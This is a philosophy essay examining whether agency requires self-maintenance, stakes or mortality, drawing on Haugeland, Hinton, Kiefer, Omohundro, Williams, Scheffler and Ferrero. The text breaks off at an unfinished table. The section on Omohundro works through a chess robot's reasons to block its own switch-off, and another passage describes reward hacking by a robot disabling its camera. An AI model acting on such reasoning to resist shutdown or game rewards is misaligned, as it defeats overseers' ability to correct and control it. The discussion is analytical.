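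A defender can weaken the view to say that a system must maintain itself to be an agent, but that its individual actions needn't aim at self-maintenance. The prisoner's metabolism makes him able to act, and he can use that ability to act against it. This version fits every case so far, but it doesn't explain why some of a system's goals are its own and others are borrowed, which self-maintenance was supposed to do. If the prisoner's goal is his own even though it works against his survival, his survival can't explain why it is his.

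The problem also arises in animals, where politics plays no part. Many female octopuses stop eating while they guard their eggs, and die around when the eggs hatch. It would be far-fetched to say that the octopus has an identity as a devoted mother.

Maturana and Varela defined life by an individual's self-production, whether or not it can reproduce. Thompson (2025), in *Could All Life Be Sentient*, suggests extending their theory so that if a self-producing system also reproduces, reproduction is part of its organisation too. An octopus that starves beside her eggs would then be carrying out part of her own organisation, even though it ends her life.

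The extension fits the biology, but it changes what counts as maintenance. The eggs are not part of the octopus, and guarding them continues her lineage rather than her own life. Her own persistence therefore doesn't explain the norm she meets. The usual explanation, which is Millikan's, is that ancestors who guarded their eggs left more descendants.

Social insects are an easier case for a defender of this view. Stapleton and Froese observe that ants, bees and termites act for the good of the colony even at their own expense. A colony marks its members chemically, replaces them, and keeps its temperature and food supply within limits, so it is a much better candidate for agency than a flock. When a honeybee dies after stinging an intruder, perhaps the colony is maintaining itself. That may well be true, but the bee also seems to have acted, and her action did not maintain her. The octopus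 usually lives alone, so we can't attribute its action to a colony instead.

Perhaps a goal can be a system's own in more than one way. Butlin reports that, for the philosopher Nicholas Shea, functions can likewise come from either natural selection or learning by feedback. We could say that finding sugar is the bacterium's own goal because of its metabolism, that guarding her eggs is the octopus's because of natural selection, and that the protest is the prisoner's because of what he has learned and come to care about. In each case, what counts as success depends on facts about the system and its history, not on what an observer wants from it. But the program that learned to play Atari games also has such a history, even though engineers chose its reward. We could exclude it only by requiring that success matter to the system's own survival, which would also exclude the prisoner's protest.

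## Whether an agent must have something to lose

Losing a game does not harm the program that learned to play Atari games. Its engineers can start the next game at once, and it will run exactly as before. Some people conclude that it isn't really trying to win, because a real agent must have something at stake in what it does. Whether they are right depends on what "at stake" means.

### Four senses of "stakes"

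An outcome can fall short of the system's goal, leave the system worse off, or end its existence. It can also bring a sanction, a penalty somebody imposes on the system for what it did. A burglar who falls through a skylight risks all four, since he could miss out on the jewels, break his leg, die, or go to prison. But each can occur without the others.

| Case | Does its goal fail? | Is it worse off? | Does it cease to exist? | Does anyone penalise it? |
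|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chess program loses a game | Yes | No | No | No |
| A smoker enjoys a cigarette that damages his lungs | No | Yes | No | No |
| A torpedo hits its target | No | No | Yes | No |
| A millionaire parks illegally to be on time for a concert, and gets a fine she will never notice | No | No | No | Yes |

The first row assumes that a chess program has a goal, at least in Dung's minimal sense. The third assumes that nothing is good or bad for a torpedo, so exploding is no worse for it than rusting in a warehouse. Even if some things were good or bad for a torpedo, it would still succeed by destroying itself.

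A negative reward is a number that makes some of a learning program's actions less likely in future. Engineers sometimes call this punishment. Anyone who thinks it leaves the program worse off needs a further argument, because a thermostat's error signal also changes what the thermostat does next, and people don't think the signal harms the thermostat.

Everything with a goal can fail to reach it. If stakes are only the possibility of failure, then requiring an agent to have stakes adds nothing to requiring it to have goals. Requiring that an agent be subject to sanctions would be too strong, because a castaway alone on an island can still act, for example by building a raft, even though nobody can penalise him. The serious dispute is therefore about whether an agent must be something that can be harmed or destroyed.

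### From acting to being able to die

Here is one way to set out the argument for a stakes requirement:

1. Something acts only if the outcomes of what it does matter to it.
2. Outcomes matter only to something that can be harmed.
3. Something can be harmed only if it can cease to exist through its own failure.

It follows that only something that can cease to exist through its own failure can act.

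Each premise has some appeal. People clearing a landslide from a road care whether they succeed, while the landslide did no better or worse by burying the road than it would have by stopping short of it. If nothing could ever be good or bad for a thing, it is hard to see why it would care about anything. Jonas's point about the precariousness of organisms supports the last premise.

The conclusion follows only if "matter" means the same thing in both claims. The claim that outcomes must matter to whatever acts is easiest to accept if "matter" means that it is trying for one outcome rather than another. The claim that outcomes matter only to something that can be harmed is easiest to accept if "matter" means being good or bad for that thing. We could accept both claims in these senses and still deny that an agent must be something that can be harmed.

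The premises could also mean either that an agent must risk harm every time it acts, or that it must be the kind of thing that can be harmed, even if its current action carries no risk. The second, looser reading resembles the view that an agent needs feedback to be available but needn't use it in every action.

Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that an agent must be able to cease to exist, not that it must eventually do so.

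### Haugeland on not giving a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland made the best-known complaint that machines have nothing at stake. He wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn", a line that *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* traces to a 1979 essay.

According to Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, he argued in his essay on understanding language that computers have no sense of self, and so no sense that an experience could diminish or enlarge it. He told a story about a friend whose pet white rat followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up the leg of her jeans that she might have crushed it by moving. She sheepishly took down her jeans and pulled it out, and the passers-by applauded.

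To translate this into German, a translator has to decide whether "sheepishly" means that she was simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland thought that only a translator who saw why the incident was embarrassing could choose correctly. He also thought that only a being with a sense of itself that matters to it, and that events can compromise, can feel embarrassment.

The woman with the rat in Haugeland's example risked a little dignity, not her life. If harm includes damage to our self-regard, the example supports the premise that outcomes matter only to something that can be harmed, but not the premise that only something that can cease to exist can be harmed. It also doesn't give us a general condition for agency, because a bacterium swims away from a noxious chemical even though it presumably has no sense of self to compromise.

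Language models now translate anecdotes like this one fluently. Either they appreciate the embarrassment, or a translator can choose the right word without appreciating it. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025), which applies the essay to language models, argues that care and the capacity to take responsibility make understanding possible. On that view, a correct translation doesn't show that the translator understood anything, which protects Haugeland's claim but means that translation can no longer be used to test it.

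Haugeland later put more weight on responsibility. In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, a 2006 interview with Pagondiotis, he says that someone who didn't give a damn whether theory and observation agreed couldn't be a scientist. A scientist can usually resolve a conflict between them with enough work, but sometimes she has to face the possibility of giving up the whole theory. Haugeland is confident that computing machines can't take responsibility in this way. He says a person can refuse to follow a rule, whereas a computer can't refuse to run whichever program has the highest priority.

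One might reply that a person who refuses on grounds of conscience is just following a higher-priority rule. Haugeland calls this idea absurd and even vile. But that leaves open what makes a person able to refuse, and he doesn't explain why a machine organised in the same way couldn't refuse too.

The scientist's stakes also differ from those in the argument about survival, because she risks a theory and perhaps many years of work. Epoché Magazine (2023) links Haugeland's line to finitude, and objects that computers cannot understand that energy, natural resources and human lives run out. But knowing that things run out is different from caring about them, and a mathematician can care a great deal about a proof without thinking about her death.

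### What "mortal" means in "mortal computation"

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton introduced the term "mortal computation" in a 2022 paper on how neural networks might learn. Ordinary computers separate software from hardware. If a laptop breaks, its owner can run the same program on another one, because both machines carry out its instructions in the same way. Hinton called such software immortal because it and anything it has learned can outlast any particular machine.

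Manufacturers have to make computer components behave very precisely. Hinton suggested that hardware could be cheaper and use less power if each device learned to work with its own irregularities. But then other devices couldn't simply copy what it had learned.

Suppose a device has to triple its input. It multiplies the input by *w* × *g*, where *w* is a setting it adjusts as it learns and *g* is a quirk of its wiring that nobody has measured. In one device, *g* is 1.5, so it learns to set *w* to 2. In another, *g* is 0.6. If we copy the setting of 2 into the second device, it multiplies its input by 1.2 instead of 3, so it has to learn its own setting, 5. If the first device breaks, its setting is useless, although it could have trained the second one by example beforehand.

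A computation is "mortal" in Hinton's sense if it is bound to particular hardware, whether or not its life is finite. If technicians could repair the first device forever without changing its quirks, its computation would be mortal but would never have to end. A digital program is immortal in this sense even if its owner is certain to delete every copy. Hinton's sense is easy to confuse with the ordinary one because human brains are mortal in both.

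### Kiefer on desire and physics

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues that desire and value require a strong form of mortal computation, in which a system's physical dynamics directly implement its cognitive dynamics. He starts from a difference between knowing and wanting. Almost any trace can store information if something can decode it, so digital computers can easily have states that resemble knowledge. Wanting is harder to implement, because a state's role in generating action from within makes it a desire.

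Kiefer thinks living things generate action from within by using entropy, which is roughly a measure of how varied and uncertain a system's states are. Their genes, bodies and nervous systems constrain which states they are likely to be in, and within those constraints they tend towards variety.

One formula he discusses is called empowerment. It measures how much control a system's actions give it over what happens next:

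*I*(*S*; *A*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S*|*A*).

Here *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about the system's next state, and *H*(*S*|*A*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know its action. For example, a mouse might be equally likely to choose any of four moves. If each move takes it to a different square, its empowerment is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If the floor is icy and every move lands it on one of the four squares at random, its empowerment is 2 − 2 = 0 bits. If it is trapped and stays put whatever it does, its empowerment is 0 − 0 = 0 bits. A mouse that sought high empowerment would avoid both the ice and the trap.

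A programmer could give the same objective to a simulated mouse, but Kiefer holds that this wouldn't be enough. Engineers design digital circuits so that small physical fluctuations don't change the result of a calculation. He argues that in living things, such fluctuations combine across scales and help produce what the whole organism does. He compares a digital system to a sign made of flaming letters. The message depends on the arrangement of the letters, so other lights would convey it just as well, and the fire would burn the same way in any other shape.

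Kiefer thinks this difference explains reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded when its sensors register no mess might switch off its camera. He says a pure reward-maximiser has no possible grounds for doing anything else, whereas living things can change the drives that control them. People deliberately change their habits, and Kiefer cites a study that found lasting changes in people's fear responses.

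Reward hacking is weak evidence that a system has no desires. Kiefer points out that people stimulate their own pleasure centres with drugs and can become addicted. He regards this behaviour as pathological, but an addict who crosses a city to buy a drug is certainly acting, and wants the drug very much. It is also unclear that people change their drives without relying on drives they already have. A woman might take up meditation to change her desires, but only because she already wants to change them. Kiefer responds to this objection that living things are motivated by more than specific goals, because they also tend to explore.

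It's also hard to see why physical randomness would make anything matter to a system. Kiefer endorses a colleague's suggestion that replacing artificial random numbers with physical noise would be a first step towards the right sort of mortal computation. If we did this to a chess program, using readings from a noisy circuit, it might play less predictably, but we'd have no more reason than before to think it cared about winning. Kiefer would want fluctuations to pervade the entire system, as he thinks they do in living things. That would be a bigger physical difference, but we'd still need an explanation of how it produced caring.

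His account also includes far more than most people would call agents. He uses fire as a pure illustration of life and says that agency and life, in this broad sense, cover roughly the same things. He concedes that the account seems to rule nothing out, since the physical parts of a computer fluctuate too. He answers that there may be no coherent agent at the scale where people attribute intelligence to AI models. But a candle flame would still seem to be a minimal agent, a conclusion most defenders of self-maintenance want to avoid.

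Kiefer rejects the idea that agency is essentially a drive for self-preservation, though his argument might seem to support the claim that agents must be able to lose their lives. He compares an organism devoted to keeping its present structure, whatever the consequences, to a cancer. He also notes that a system's anticipated destruction would affect its motivation only if the system associated it with a high cost or low reward. A system could therefore be bound to hardware that will break without being motivated to keep it intact.

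### Three people with little at stake

A woman works two jobs and spends everything she can spare on vaccines for children she will never meet. She also leaves her house to the same cause in her will. Whether the children get their vaccines matters to her, so her case is consistent with the premise that outcomes must matter to an agent. But it's hard to see how the outcome of her will could harm her, because she will be dead by then, and she knows this when she signs it.

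She cares about the children, and that is why she would be disappointed to hear that they had gone without vaccines. Her aim therefore doesn't seem to be to avoid disappointment or guilt. In the case of the will, she will have died before she could learn whether the children got the vaccines.

Another reply is that the failure of her plans would harm her even after her death. Some philosophers believe this, but it stretches "harm" to include the mere failure of a goal. A chess program with a goal could then be harmed by losing a game, whether or not it could be destroyed. This would undermine the premise that only something that can cease to exist can be harmed.

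A better reply is that the woman could still get ill or break her leg, so she meets the looser requirement that an agent be something that can be harmed. But her vulnerability doesn't explain why she cares about the children, and we still need a reason to think that someone who couldn't be harmed couldn't care about them. Perhaps only someone who has suffered could understand why the children need vaccines. This claim about how people come to care needs evidence, and it doesn't obviously apply to bacteria, which presumably don't understand anything.

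Kiefer gives a more radical explanation of altruism. He says life itself has learned to be selfish, because living things tend to increase the entropy of the universe even when they seem to be looking after themselves. But a stone rolling down a hill also turns useful energy into heat, and we don't call it selfless. Whether or not his theory is true, the woman's concern for the children is evidence against the harm premise.

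An old man who isn't in pain or distress might not mind whether he wakes up tomorrow. He has had a long life and is content for it to end, but he still waters his tomatoes and protects them from slugs. He can die, so he isn't a counterexample to the premise that only something that can cease to exist can be harmed. But the possibility of his death doesn't explain why the tomatoes matter to him, even if dying would be bad for him.

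Pain is a more direct problem for this premise. If a woman who couldn't die burned her hand on a stove, she would be worse off even though her existence was never in danger. Pain may well have evolved because it helped our mortal ancestors avoid injury, as a defender could say, but her burn would still hurt just as much.

The phrase "through its own failure" is also a problem. A paralysed patient kept alive by a ventilator, a feeding tube and a team of nurses may survive whatever she decides to do. She can still be harmed, and she can still act, for example by dictating a letter with her eyes. A defender might answer that she would die if her cells stopped working, but then "its own failure" means the failure of her cells rather than of her actions.

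The last of the three is a man playing patience on a train. He has no money on the game, nobody is watching, and he'll have forgotten it by the next station. He still moves a card to free a king. If he loses, he fails to reach his goal but is no worse off. Even the pleasure of winning needn't be at stake, because he might enjoy a close defeat more than an easy win and still be trying to win. His game is a counterexample to the strict claim that every action must put its agent at risk, but not to the looser claim, because plenty of other things could harm him.

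The game also makes it harder to explain why a chess program isn't trying to win. The man would lose nothing that matters outside the game, so we can't distinguish him from the program by what each would lose. If the difference is that he cares about winning, we need an account of caring. If caring only means choosing moves because they help him win, the program seems to do that too. Aiming at an outcome may also be too much to require of every action, since a man who idly drums his fingers on a table is doing something without aiming at any.

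All three people are vulnerable human beings, so none of them is a counterexample to the claim that an agent must be able to be harmed in some way at some time. A counterexample would have to act but be impossible to harm. The two sides disagree, among other things, about whether any machine fits that description.

### Goals first, survival second

The stakes argument starts with a being that could perish and derives its goals from its needs. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro started instead with goals and argued that having them gives a system a reason to survive. One of his examples was a chess-playing robot. If it wants to win games, it has a reason to prevent its own destruction, because it could never play again once destroyed.

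Suppose the robot's only goal is to win as many games as it can, and it wins 60% of them. Its owner is about to switch it off, but if left on it could play another 100 games. If it does nothing, it will win no more games. If it can prevent the switch-off in the time it takes to play five games, it can play the other 95 and win about 57. It therefore has a reason to stay on, even if nobody gave it survival as a goal and being off isn't unpleasant.

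A robot can reason this way only if it can represent its off switch and work out what would happen if someone used it. An ordinary chess program represents only the game, so it can't do this even if it has the goal of winning.

Whether an agent has a reason to survive also depends on its goal. If the robot's only goal is to win its current game, it has no reason to survive after the game ends. If its goal is for its team to win as many games as possible, and a replacement would win 80% of them, it should let the replacement take over. If the replacement is an exact copy, the goal gives the robot no reason to prefer continuing over letting the copy take its place. A torpedo's goal gives it no reason to survive an explosion that destroys its target.

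People have goal-based reasons to survive too. A father might stop smoking because his young children need him, even if he wouldn't for his own sake.

If Omohundro is right, the fact that things with goals tend to protect themselves doesn't show that goals come from a need to survive. Their goals may come first and give them a reason to survive. This also suggests a reply to Haugeland. An AI system whose only goal was to make paperclips, and which was powerful enough to turn whatever it could reach into them, would give a damn about paperclips, and about its own survival as a means of making them.

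But this reply assumes that the system has a goal. Someone who thinks that only vulnerable things can have goals will say that the paperclip maker and the chess robot merely behave as if they had goals. Omohundro's argument cannot settle that question, because it starts from the premise that the system has goals. It does show that guarding an off switch wouldn't prove that survival was the robot's original goal.

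The two explanations may also be true of different systems. A bacterium's need for sugar plausibly comes before anything we'd call its goals, whereas the robot's reason to stay on comes from its goal of winning. If so, we can accept the usual account of why organisms pursue goals without assuming every agent must be like them.

### Does robust agency need a self?

An essay on an online forum makes a more practical case for stakes. It claims that agency can be robust in changing or hostile surroundings only if the agent actively maintains a self distinct from them. The essay describes this self as an arrangement that makes it easier for many simpler parts to work together, and doesn't claim that it is anything beyond those parts. A company similarly saves its members the trouble of negotiating a new contract for every task.

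Its main reason is that thinking has drawbacks as well as benefits. In the eighteenth century, teams of people calculated nautical tables in advance because a delay of a couple of hours at sea could determine whether a ship reached port or was wrecked. An agent has to decide what to think about and for how long. The essay concludes that there must be some "I" that suffers the drawbacks and weighs them against the benefits, and that agents that fail to do this don't last long.

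One objection is that computer programs are tools and don't have to fight for survival. The essay replies that engineers don't control learning systems closely enough to be confident of this. It also considers whether people could just discard any system that developed a self. It accepts that a program that only plays Go may not need a self, but argues that a system that has to keep adapting to new situations may. It acknowledges that this is speculative, and suggests that future AI systems might make self-preservation their main aim.

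The argument from costs seems to prove less than the essay claims. A chess program with two minutes left on its clock and twenty moves to make will lose if it thinks for too long, so it has to keep track of its time and decide how much thought each move is worth. This gives it stakes only in the sense that it can fail to reach its goal. The time limit gives no reason to think that the program can be harmed or has to keep itself in existence.

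A system can also rely on others for its upkeep. An autopilot can hold an aircraft on course through turbulence even though mechanics do all the repairs. A defender of the essay could reply that this arrangement will fail if conditions change too much and no mechanic is available. That is a good reason to expect self-maintaining systems to last longer in unpredictable surroundings. But it concerns only how long a system can keep acting, and a system can act even if it does so for just an hour.

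## Whether an immortal human would still be an agent

Suppose a doctor secretly gives a woman a pill on Tuesday that will stop her from ever dying. On Wednesday she makes a cup of tea, just as she did on Monday. If only something certain to stop existing can be an agent, she acted on Monday but not on Wednesday, although neither she nor anyone watching could tell the difference. The only difference is whether she will die decades later.

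A defender of the condition could say that the woman's belief that she will die is what matters, so she is still an agent on Wednesday because she doesn't know about the pill. But small children reach for toys and hide from their parents before they have any idea that they will die. And when the doctor tells the woman about the pill, she may cancel her life insurance and put off learning Greek, which she could hardly do if she had stopped being an agent.

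Philosophers who defend mortality usually argue that an endless life would be unbearable, or that we couldn't recognise it as a human life. Either could be true of an immortal who is still an agent, such as a woman who goes on making tea. But some of their arguments concern decisions and values, which are closely enough related to agency that we need to examine what those arguments establish.

### What the pill might do

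The pill might only stop the woman's ageing. The John Templeton Foundation (2021) reports that researchers on its immortality project investigated how the hydra, a simple water animal, avoids ageing altogether. A hydra can still starve, and the woman could still die in an accident.

Whether she will die then depends on her risks. If she has a one-in-four chance of a fatal accident every century, her chance of surviving ten centuries is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, and her chance of surviving fifty is less than one in a million. Her chance of living forever is zero, so her death is as good as certain even though nothing fixes its date. But suppose she gets better at avoiding danger, so that her risk is 1/4 in the first century, 1/8 in the second, 1/16 in the third, and so on. Her chance of never dying is then

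3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 58%.

In *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality*, Ferrero (2015) calls a person contingently immortal if she is never completely safe from death but isn't certain to die. Her immortality is contingent because it depends on her skill and luck.

A stronger pill might guarantee that no accident, illness or mistake could kill her. An essay published by IEET, an institute concerned with emerging technologies, distinguishes a life that nothing can end from one that only the person's own choice can end.

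Guaranteed immortality takes away her vulnerability as well as the certainty of her death, so the contingently immortal woman is a cleaner test.

### Elina Makropulos

In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams discussed Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. She took an elixir of life and has been 42 years old for three hundred years. She is now bored and indifferent to everything. She refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

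Williams thought that Elina's boredom was no accident. In *Agency, Narrative, and Mortality*, Altshuler sets out the argument as a choice between two kinds of endless life. If Elina's character stays the same, she will eventually run out of what Williams called categorical desires, which are desires that give her a reason to go on living, such as a desire to finish an opera she is writing. A desire to be warm is different, because she may want to be warm only if she is going to be alive anyway. If her character keeps changing, she may find new things to live for, but she may also become so different that her present self has no reason to care about that future.

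John Martin Fischer has been Williams's most persistent critic. According to Mortality Matters, a podcast about his book *Death, Immortality, and Meaning in Life*, he takes two conditions from Williams: an immortal must remain the same person and must continue to have reasons to live. Fischer thinks that someone with a fairly stable character could meet both, because a person can enjoy many pleasures, such as a good dinner or a favourite piece of music, again and again if she leaves enough time in between. Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's conclusion, that some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living forever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

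This dispute is about whether immortality would be good for us. Elina's refusal of the elixir was as clear an action as any in the play, so she was still an agent when she refused it. Even without categorical desires, she could put on a coat because she was cold. According to the standard theory, which explains actions by desires and beliefs, she would no longer act if she lost every desire. But a mortal could lose every desire too, and would stop acting for the same reason.

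### Scheffler on limited time

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler made a more radical claim, that an eternal life would "in a sense, be no life at all." He compared a life without limits in time to a circle without a circumference. The essay published by IEET finds three reasons in his book:

1. We judge success by the stages of a life. Learning to read is an achievement for a small child but not for most adults, and these stages belong to a life that ends.
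2. Concepts such as loss, illness, danger, safety and gain get much of their content from our knowledge that we could die at any moment and will die eventually.
3. We make every decision with limited time. An immortal could always do later what she didn't do now, so there would be little left of deciding as we know it.

Scheffler concluded that we have to work out what is worth doing because we can't do everything, and he doubted that beings without that pressure would be guided by values at all. In *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, he argues that our deaths are necessary for us to stay confident that our activities are valuable, although he also thinks it is reasonable to fear death.

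The argument from stages depends on the lives people happen to have. Ferrero replies that we can easily imagine someone who grows up and then stays in the mature stage forever. He also discusses the related view that a life is a story and needs an ending. Music can reach one harmonic resolution after another without stopping, and a life could do the same. Death doesn't reliably provide an ending either. Altshuler compares dying to an author's abandoning a novel on the eve of a battle, which leaves the story unfinished.

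The argument about value has a different problem, which is that Scheffler emphasizes our *recognition* that we will die. As Oskam and Buben (2026) report in *Bergson, Heidegger, and the Temporality of Immortality*, Preston Greene observed in 2017 that the mere appearance of limited time might then be enough. An indestructible person who wrongly believed she could die might have the same values as a mortal. The woman who hasn't yet heard about her pill is in this position. To exclude her, Scheffler would have to claim that her time must really be limited, but it's hard to see how a limit could shape her values except through her beliefs about it.

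Scheffler's claim that an immortal could never make a real decision comes closest to implying that immortals would not be agents. Even if true, it wouldn't show that they couldn't act. A dog chasing a stranger and a man idly drumming his fingers are both doing something, and neither needs to weigh up how to spend a limited life. But it still matters whether Scheffler is right, because an immortal who could never make a real decision would lack much of what we value in human agency.

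### Paths that close for good

Ferrero agrees that loss, risk, decision and value are central to our lives, but he thinks Scheffler is wrong about where they come from. Some losses, such as pain, don't depend on our time being limited. A friend's betrayal, or a rejection from an orchestra, is also a loss when it happens, even if we later win back the friend or get into the orchestra.

Other losses depend on what we give up by choosing. A person's life could take many paths, which branch at every choice. When she takes one branch, she may lose something on another that she can never reach again. Ferrero calls this a permanent opportunity cost. She needn't want what she loses. If a prisoner has to choose between two cells that are horrible in different ways, and can never see the other one, the choice still has a permanent opportunity cost.

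A person faces what he calls structural scarcity of opportunities when a choice permanently rules out an option that nothing else can fully replace. This doesn't depend on the number of options. Someone with only two job offers faces it if accepting one means never getting the other, while a diner choosing from a thousand dishes doesn't if all of them will be available every night.

In our world these costs accumulate. A woman who studies medicine instead of music at eighteen also loses the musicians she would have met at twenty and whatever she might have written with them at thirty. Each later choice takes her further from that life. Ferrero argues that this accumulation is why deliberation, urgency, risk and achievement make sense to us. It also explains a kind of regret that involves no blame, since the doctor can regret giving up music even if she was right to choose medicine.

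Niko Kolodny had already made a similar point in his comments on Scheffler in the same book. He observed that time can be scarce even in an endless life, and that this could explain much of what Scheffler attributed to mortality. Ferrero agrees but thinks that scarce opportunities are more fundamental. If a ship sails tonight, even an immortal passenger has little time to catch it.

Connie Rosati had connected scarce opportunities with regret and agency in 2007 and 2013. She held that an agent must be able to imagine doing otherwise when she decides what to do. She once called the scarcity of opportunities "a kind of mortality that arises repeatedly within a life." Ferrero thinks this phrase is misleading, because losing an option isn't a way of dying. He also traces the wish for endless life to our existence as agents who act over time, whereas Rosati emphasises our capacity to govern ourselves.

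### Four lives

Ferrero defines structural abundance, the opposite of structural scarcity, by three conditions. First, we never permanently lose one option by choosing another, either because the options are equivalent or because the ones we pass up will become available again. Second, we have room for mistakes and delays. Third, we have enough time and ability to go through all the options in any order, even allowing for them.

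To see how this differs from having endless time, suppose a woman can spend ten years learning to blow glass from a master, or ten years sailing round the world with her brother. In one world, the master and the brother will wait as long as she likes, and neither experience will change. In the other, the ship leaves tonight and won't return, and the master will take another pupil if she goes. The mortal version of her has 60 healthy years left, while the immortal version doesn't age.

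| | Both options stay open | Choosing one closes the other for good |
|---|---|---|
| Mortal | She does both in 20 years and has 40 to spare. She gives up nothing. | She learns to blow glass and never makes the voyage, or the reverse. |
| Immortal | She does both in whichever order she likes. She gives up nothing. | She loses the same thing, and may regret it forever. |

Finite time is neither necessary nor sufficient for scarcity, because an immortal woman's options can close and a mortal woman's can stay open. Whether either woman has a hard choice to make depends on what happens to her options.

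Scheffler is right that death makes time scarce for most people. If the mortal woman had seven such ten-year projects instead of two, and all of them stayed open, she would need 70 years but have only 60, so she would have to give one up because she was going to die. Real people could spend time on far more than seven things. But death makes their time scarce by closing off opportunities, and other things can do that too.

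Repetition complicates the case where everything stays open. The woman might love to sail round the world a second time. Ferrero says that if the repeat has value of its own, it counts as a further opportunity, so she may lose it by dying. He thinks this is a different kind of loss, since she would be giving up a repeat rather than a life she never tried. He leaves open whether an endless life of worthwhile repeats could support everything Scheffler cares about.

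### Does everything happen eventually?

An obvious objection is that the immortal woman's loss isn't permanent, because the ship will come back. The immortals in Jorge Luis Borges's story know that "in an infinite period of time, all things happen to all men." If that were true, no option would close permanently, and an endless life would always be one of abundance.

Ferrero calls this the combinatorial picture of endless time and contrasts it with two others. On the cyclical picture, the same circumstances keep repeating, perhaps along with the same actions. On the directional picture, new paths keep branching, and the ones a person doesn't take stay out of reach. He argues that we can't tell from the idea of infinite time which of these pictures is true.

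Arithmetic supports him. Someone who counts 2, 4, 6 and so on forever will never reach 3. If the ship had a one-in-four chance of returning each century, it would almost certainly return eventually. But if that chance started at one in four and halved every century, the calculation for fatal accidents would apply again, and the ship would have about a 58% chance of never returning. Even if it did return, another voyage might not replace the one she missed, because her brother might no longer want her company.

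On the directional picture, the woman's losses never stop adding up. If she chooses between two such projects every ten years, she will have lost a hundred of them after a thousand years. The cyclical picture is harder to classify. If her choices repeat exactly, the ship leaves in every cycle, but she always blows glass and never goes to sea.

Aaron Smuts argued in 2011 that immortals would run out of things to accomplish because their abilities are limited, and would be left with a few options that were always open. Ferrero replies that immortals might acquire new abilities, and that some projects might go on indefinitely even if they didn't. Even if immortals did run out of things to accomplish, their lives would be recognisable until then.

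He conjectures that an endless life under scarcity is possible. He doesn't claim to have proved it, but says that anyone who thinks mortality is necessary must show what is wrong with the conjecture. The conjecture is about what we can coherently conceive, so it doesn't require our universe to last forever or to supply new opportunities forever.

Oskam and Buben reach a similar conclusion, partly through Henri Bergson's idea that we live time as a continuous flow, not as a row of separate moments. An immortal who wants to become the world's greatest hot-dog eater has to compete while people still hold hot-dog-eating contests. If she lost someone's love, she would have to live with that loss forever, whereas a mortal's regrets end when she dies. These examples work because the contests end and the lover doesn't return, so the opportunities close. But Oskam and Buben also suggest that time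 is scarce simply because it flows and we can't reverse it. That doesn't seem to be enough to make time scarce, since it also flows for the woman whose master and brother will always wait for her, and she loses nothing by choosing.

### Agency with nothing to lose by waiting

Scheffler may be right, and Ferrero agrees, that not much urgency, achievement or hard choice would be left in the life of an immortal whose options never close. But Ferrero says that she would still exercise agency over time in a minimal form. His later chapter *Diachronic Agency* (2022) explains that we can't act directly at a distance in time, so we have to carry out long projects through a series of momentary actions. If she wants tea, she has to boil the water before she pours it, and if she forgets to fill the kettle, she has to notice and go back.

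She therefore has a goal, gets feedback and corrects her mistakes. She also acts for a reason, because she wants tea and believes that filling the kettle is how to get it. She can even meet Rosati's requirement, because she can imagine making coffee instead. She can choose tea today even though the coffee will still be there tomorrow.

An immortal human who wants tea can pick a day to make it, even though no day is better than the rest. A critic might ask why she would ever do so if she loses nothing by waiting another day. Putting it off once wouldn't stop her from getting what she wants, but if she puts it off every day, she will never drink any tea, and she can avoid that by picking a day.

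She may also have a reason to prefer today. If she is thirsty, waiting is unpleasant, and drinking tomorrow won't relieve today's thirst. Greene argued that immortals would set priorities much as we do, because they would prefer good experiences to come sooner and bad ones later. Even if that preference is irrational, as some people might say, it is hardly a reason to deny that someone who has it can act.

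### Holding oneself together

Ferrero concedes that perhaps we can fully understand agency only in connection with the danger of ceasing to exist, which might seem to help the defenders of mortality. He has in mind an idea from Christine Korsgaard about rational agents, although philosophers who appeal to biological self-maintenance say something similar about organisms.

Korsgaard starts from the fact that a person has many conflicting motives but only one body. A woman who is hungry, tired and late for work can't eat, sleep and run for the bus at once. If she switched whenever another motive became slightly stronger, she would start towards the kitchen, turn back to bed and never get anywhere. To get much done, she has to decide which motives to act on, for reasons she is willing to stick to. As Altshuler explains, Korsgaard thinks that deciding in this way also unites a person over time.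 "You are one continuing person," she wrote, "because you have one life to lead."

On this view, an agent has to keep herself unified enough to act as one person, and she can fail. A small failure might be abandoning a diet after an hour. In the worst case, she would lose that unity permanently, and no one would be left to make decisions, even if her body kept breathing. A human with an indestructible body might therefore still stop being an agent.

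Ferrero distinguishes this liability from the danger of uncontrollable events, such as a falling rock. He thinks we can conceive of an agent who is safe from falling rocks. But it may be essential to a rational agent that she could destroy herself as an agent by using her reason disastrously badly. This liability doesn't make the end of her existence certain, because she might hold herself together indefinitely if she used her reason well and conditions stayed favourable.

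One might question even this concession. Holding herself together may count as an achievement only if the woman can fail at it, but it doesn't follow that she must be able to fail permanently. Suppose that whenever her motives pulled her apart, she recovered after an hour. She could still govern herself better or worse, and have reasons to try harder, without ever risking the end of her agency. Ferrero himself says only that we must accept the danger *if* reason really requires it.

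Ferrero argues that an immortal would not have to hold an infinite life together, which others may worry is impossible. At any time, a person is under pressure to keep her commitments and make her projects fit together only over a limited stretch of her life. Someone of fifty, for example, may feel no obligation to become the astronaut she wanted to be at seven. If this stretch reaches 50 years in each direction, an immortal never has to reconcile more than a century of her life at once. At age 1,000, the stretch runs from 950 to 1,050. At 1,080, it runs from 1,030 to 1,130 and partly overlaps with the first. By 1,200, it no longer overlaps with the first at all.

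This also weakens the worry that an immortal would change too much to remain an agent. At 10,000, she can act on whatever she cares about then, even if she had no idea at 1,000 what that would be. Not knowing may give her little reason at 1,000 to look forward to being 10,000, which was Williams's point.

### Agents and human beings

Ferrero distinguishes between thinking of ourselves as agents who act over time and as human beings with a particular biology. He accepts that some things we value may depend on our being creatures that die. The table applies this distinction to the features of human life used in the arguments about immortality.

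| Feature | Does it require opportunities to close for good? | Does it require certain death? |
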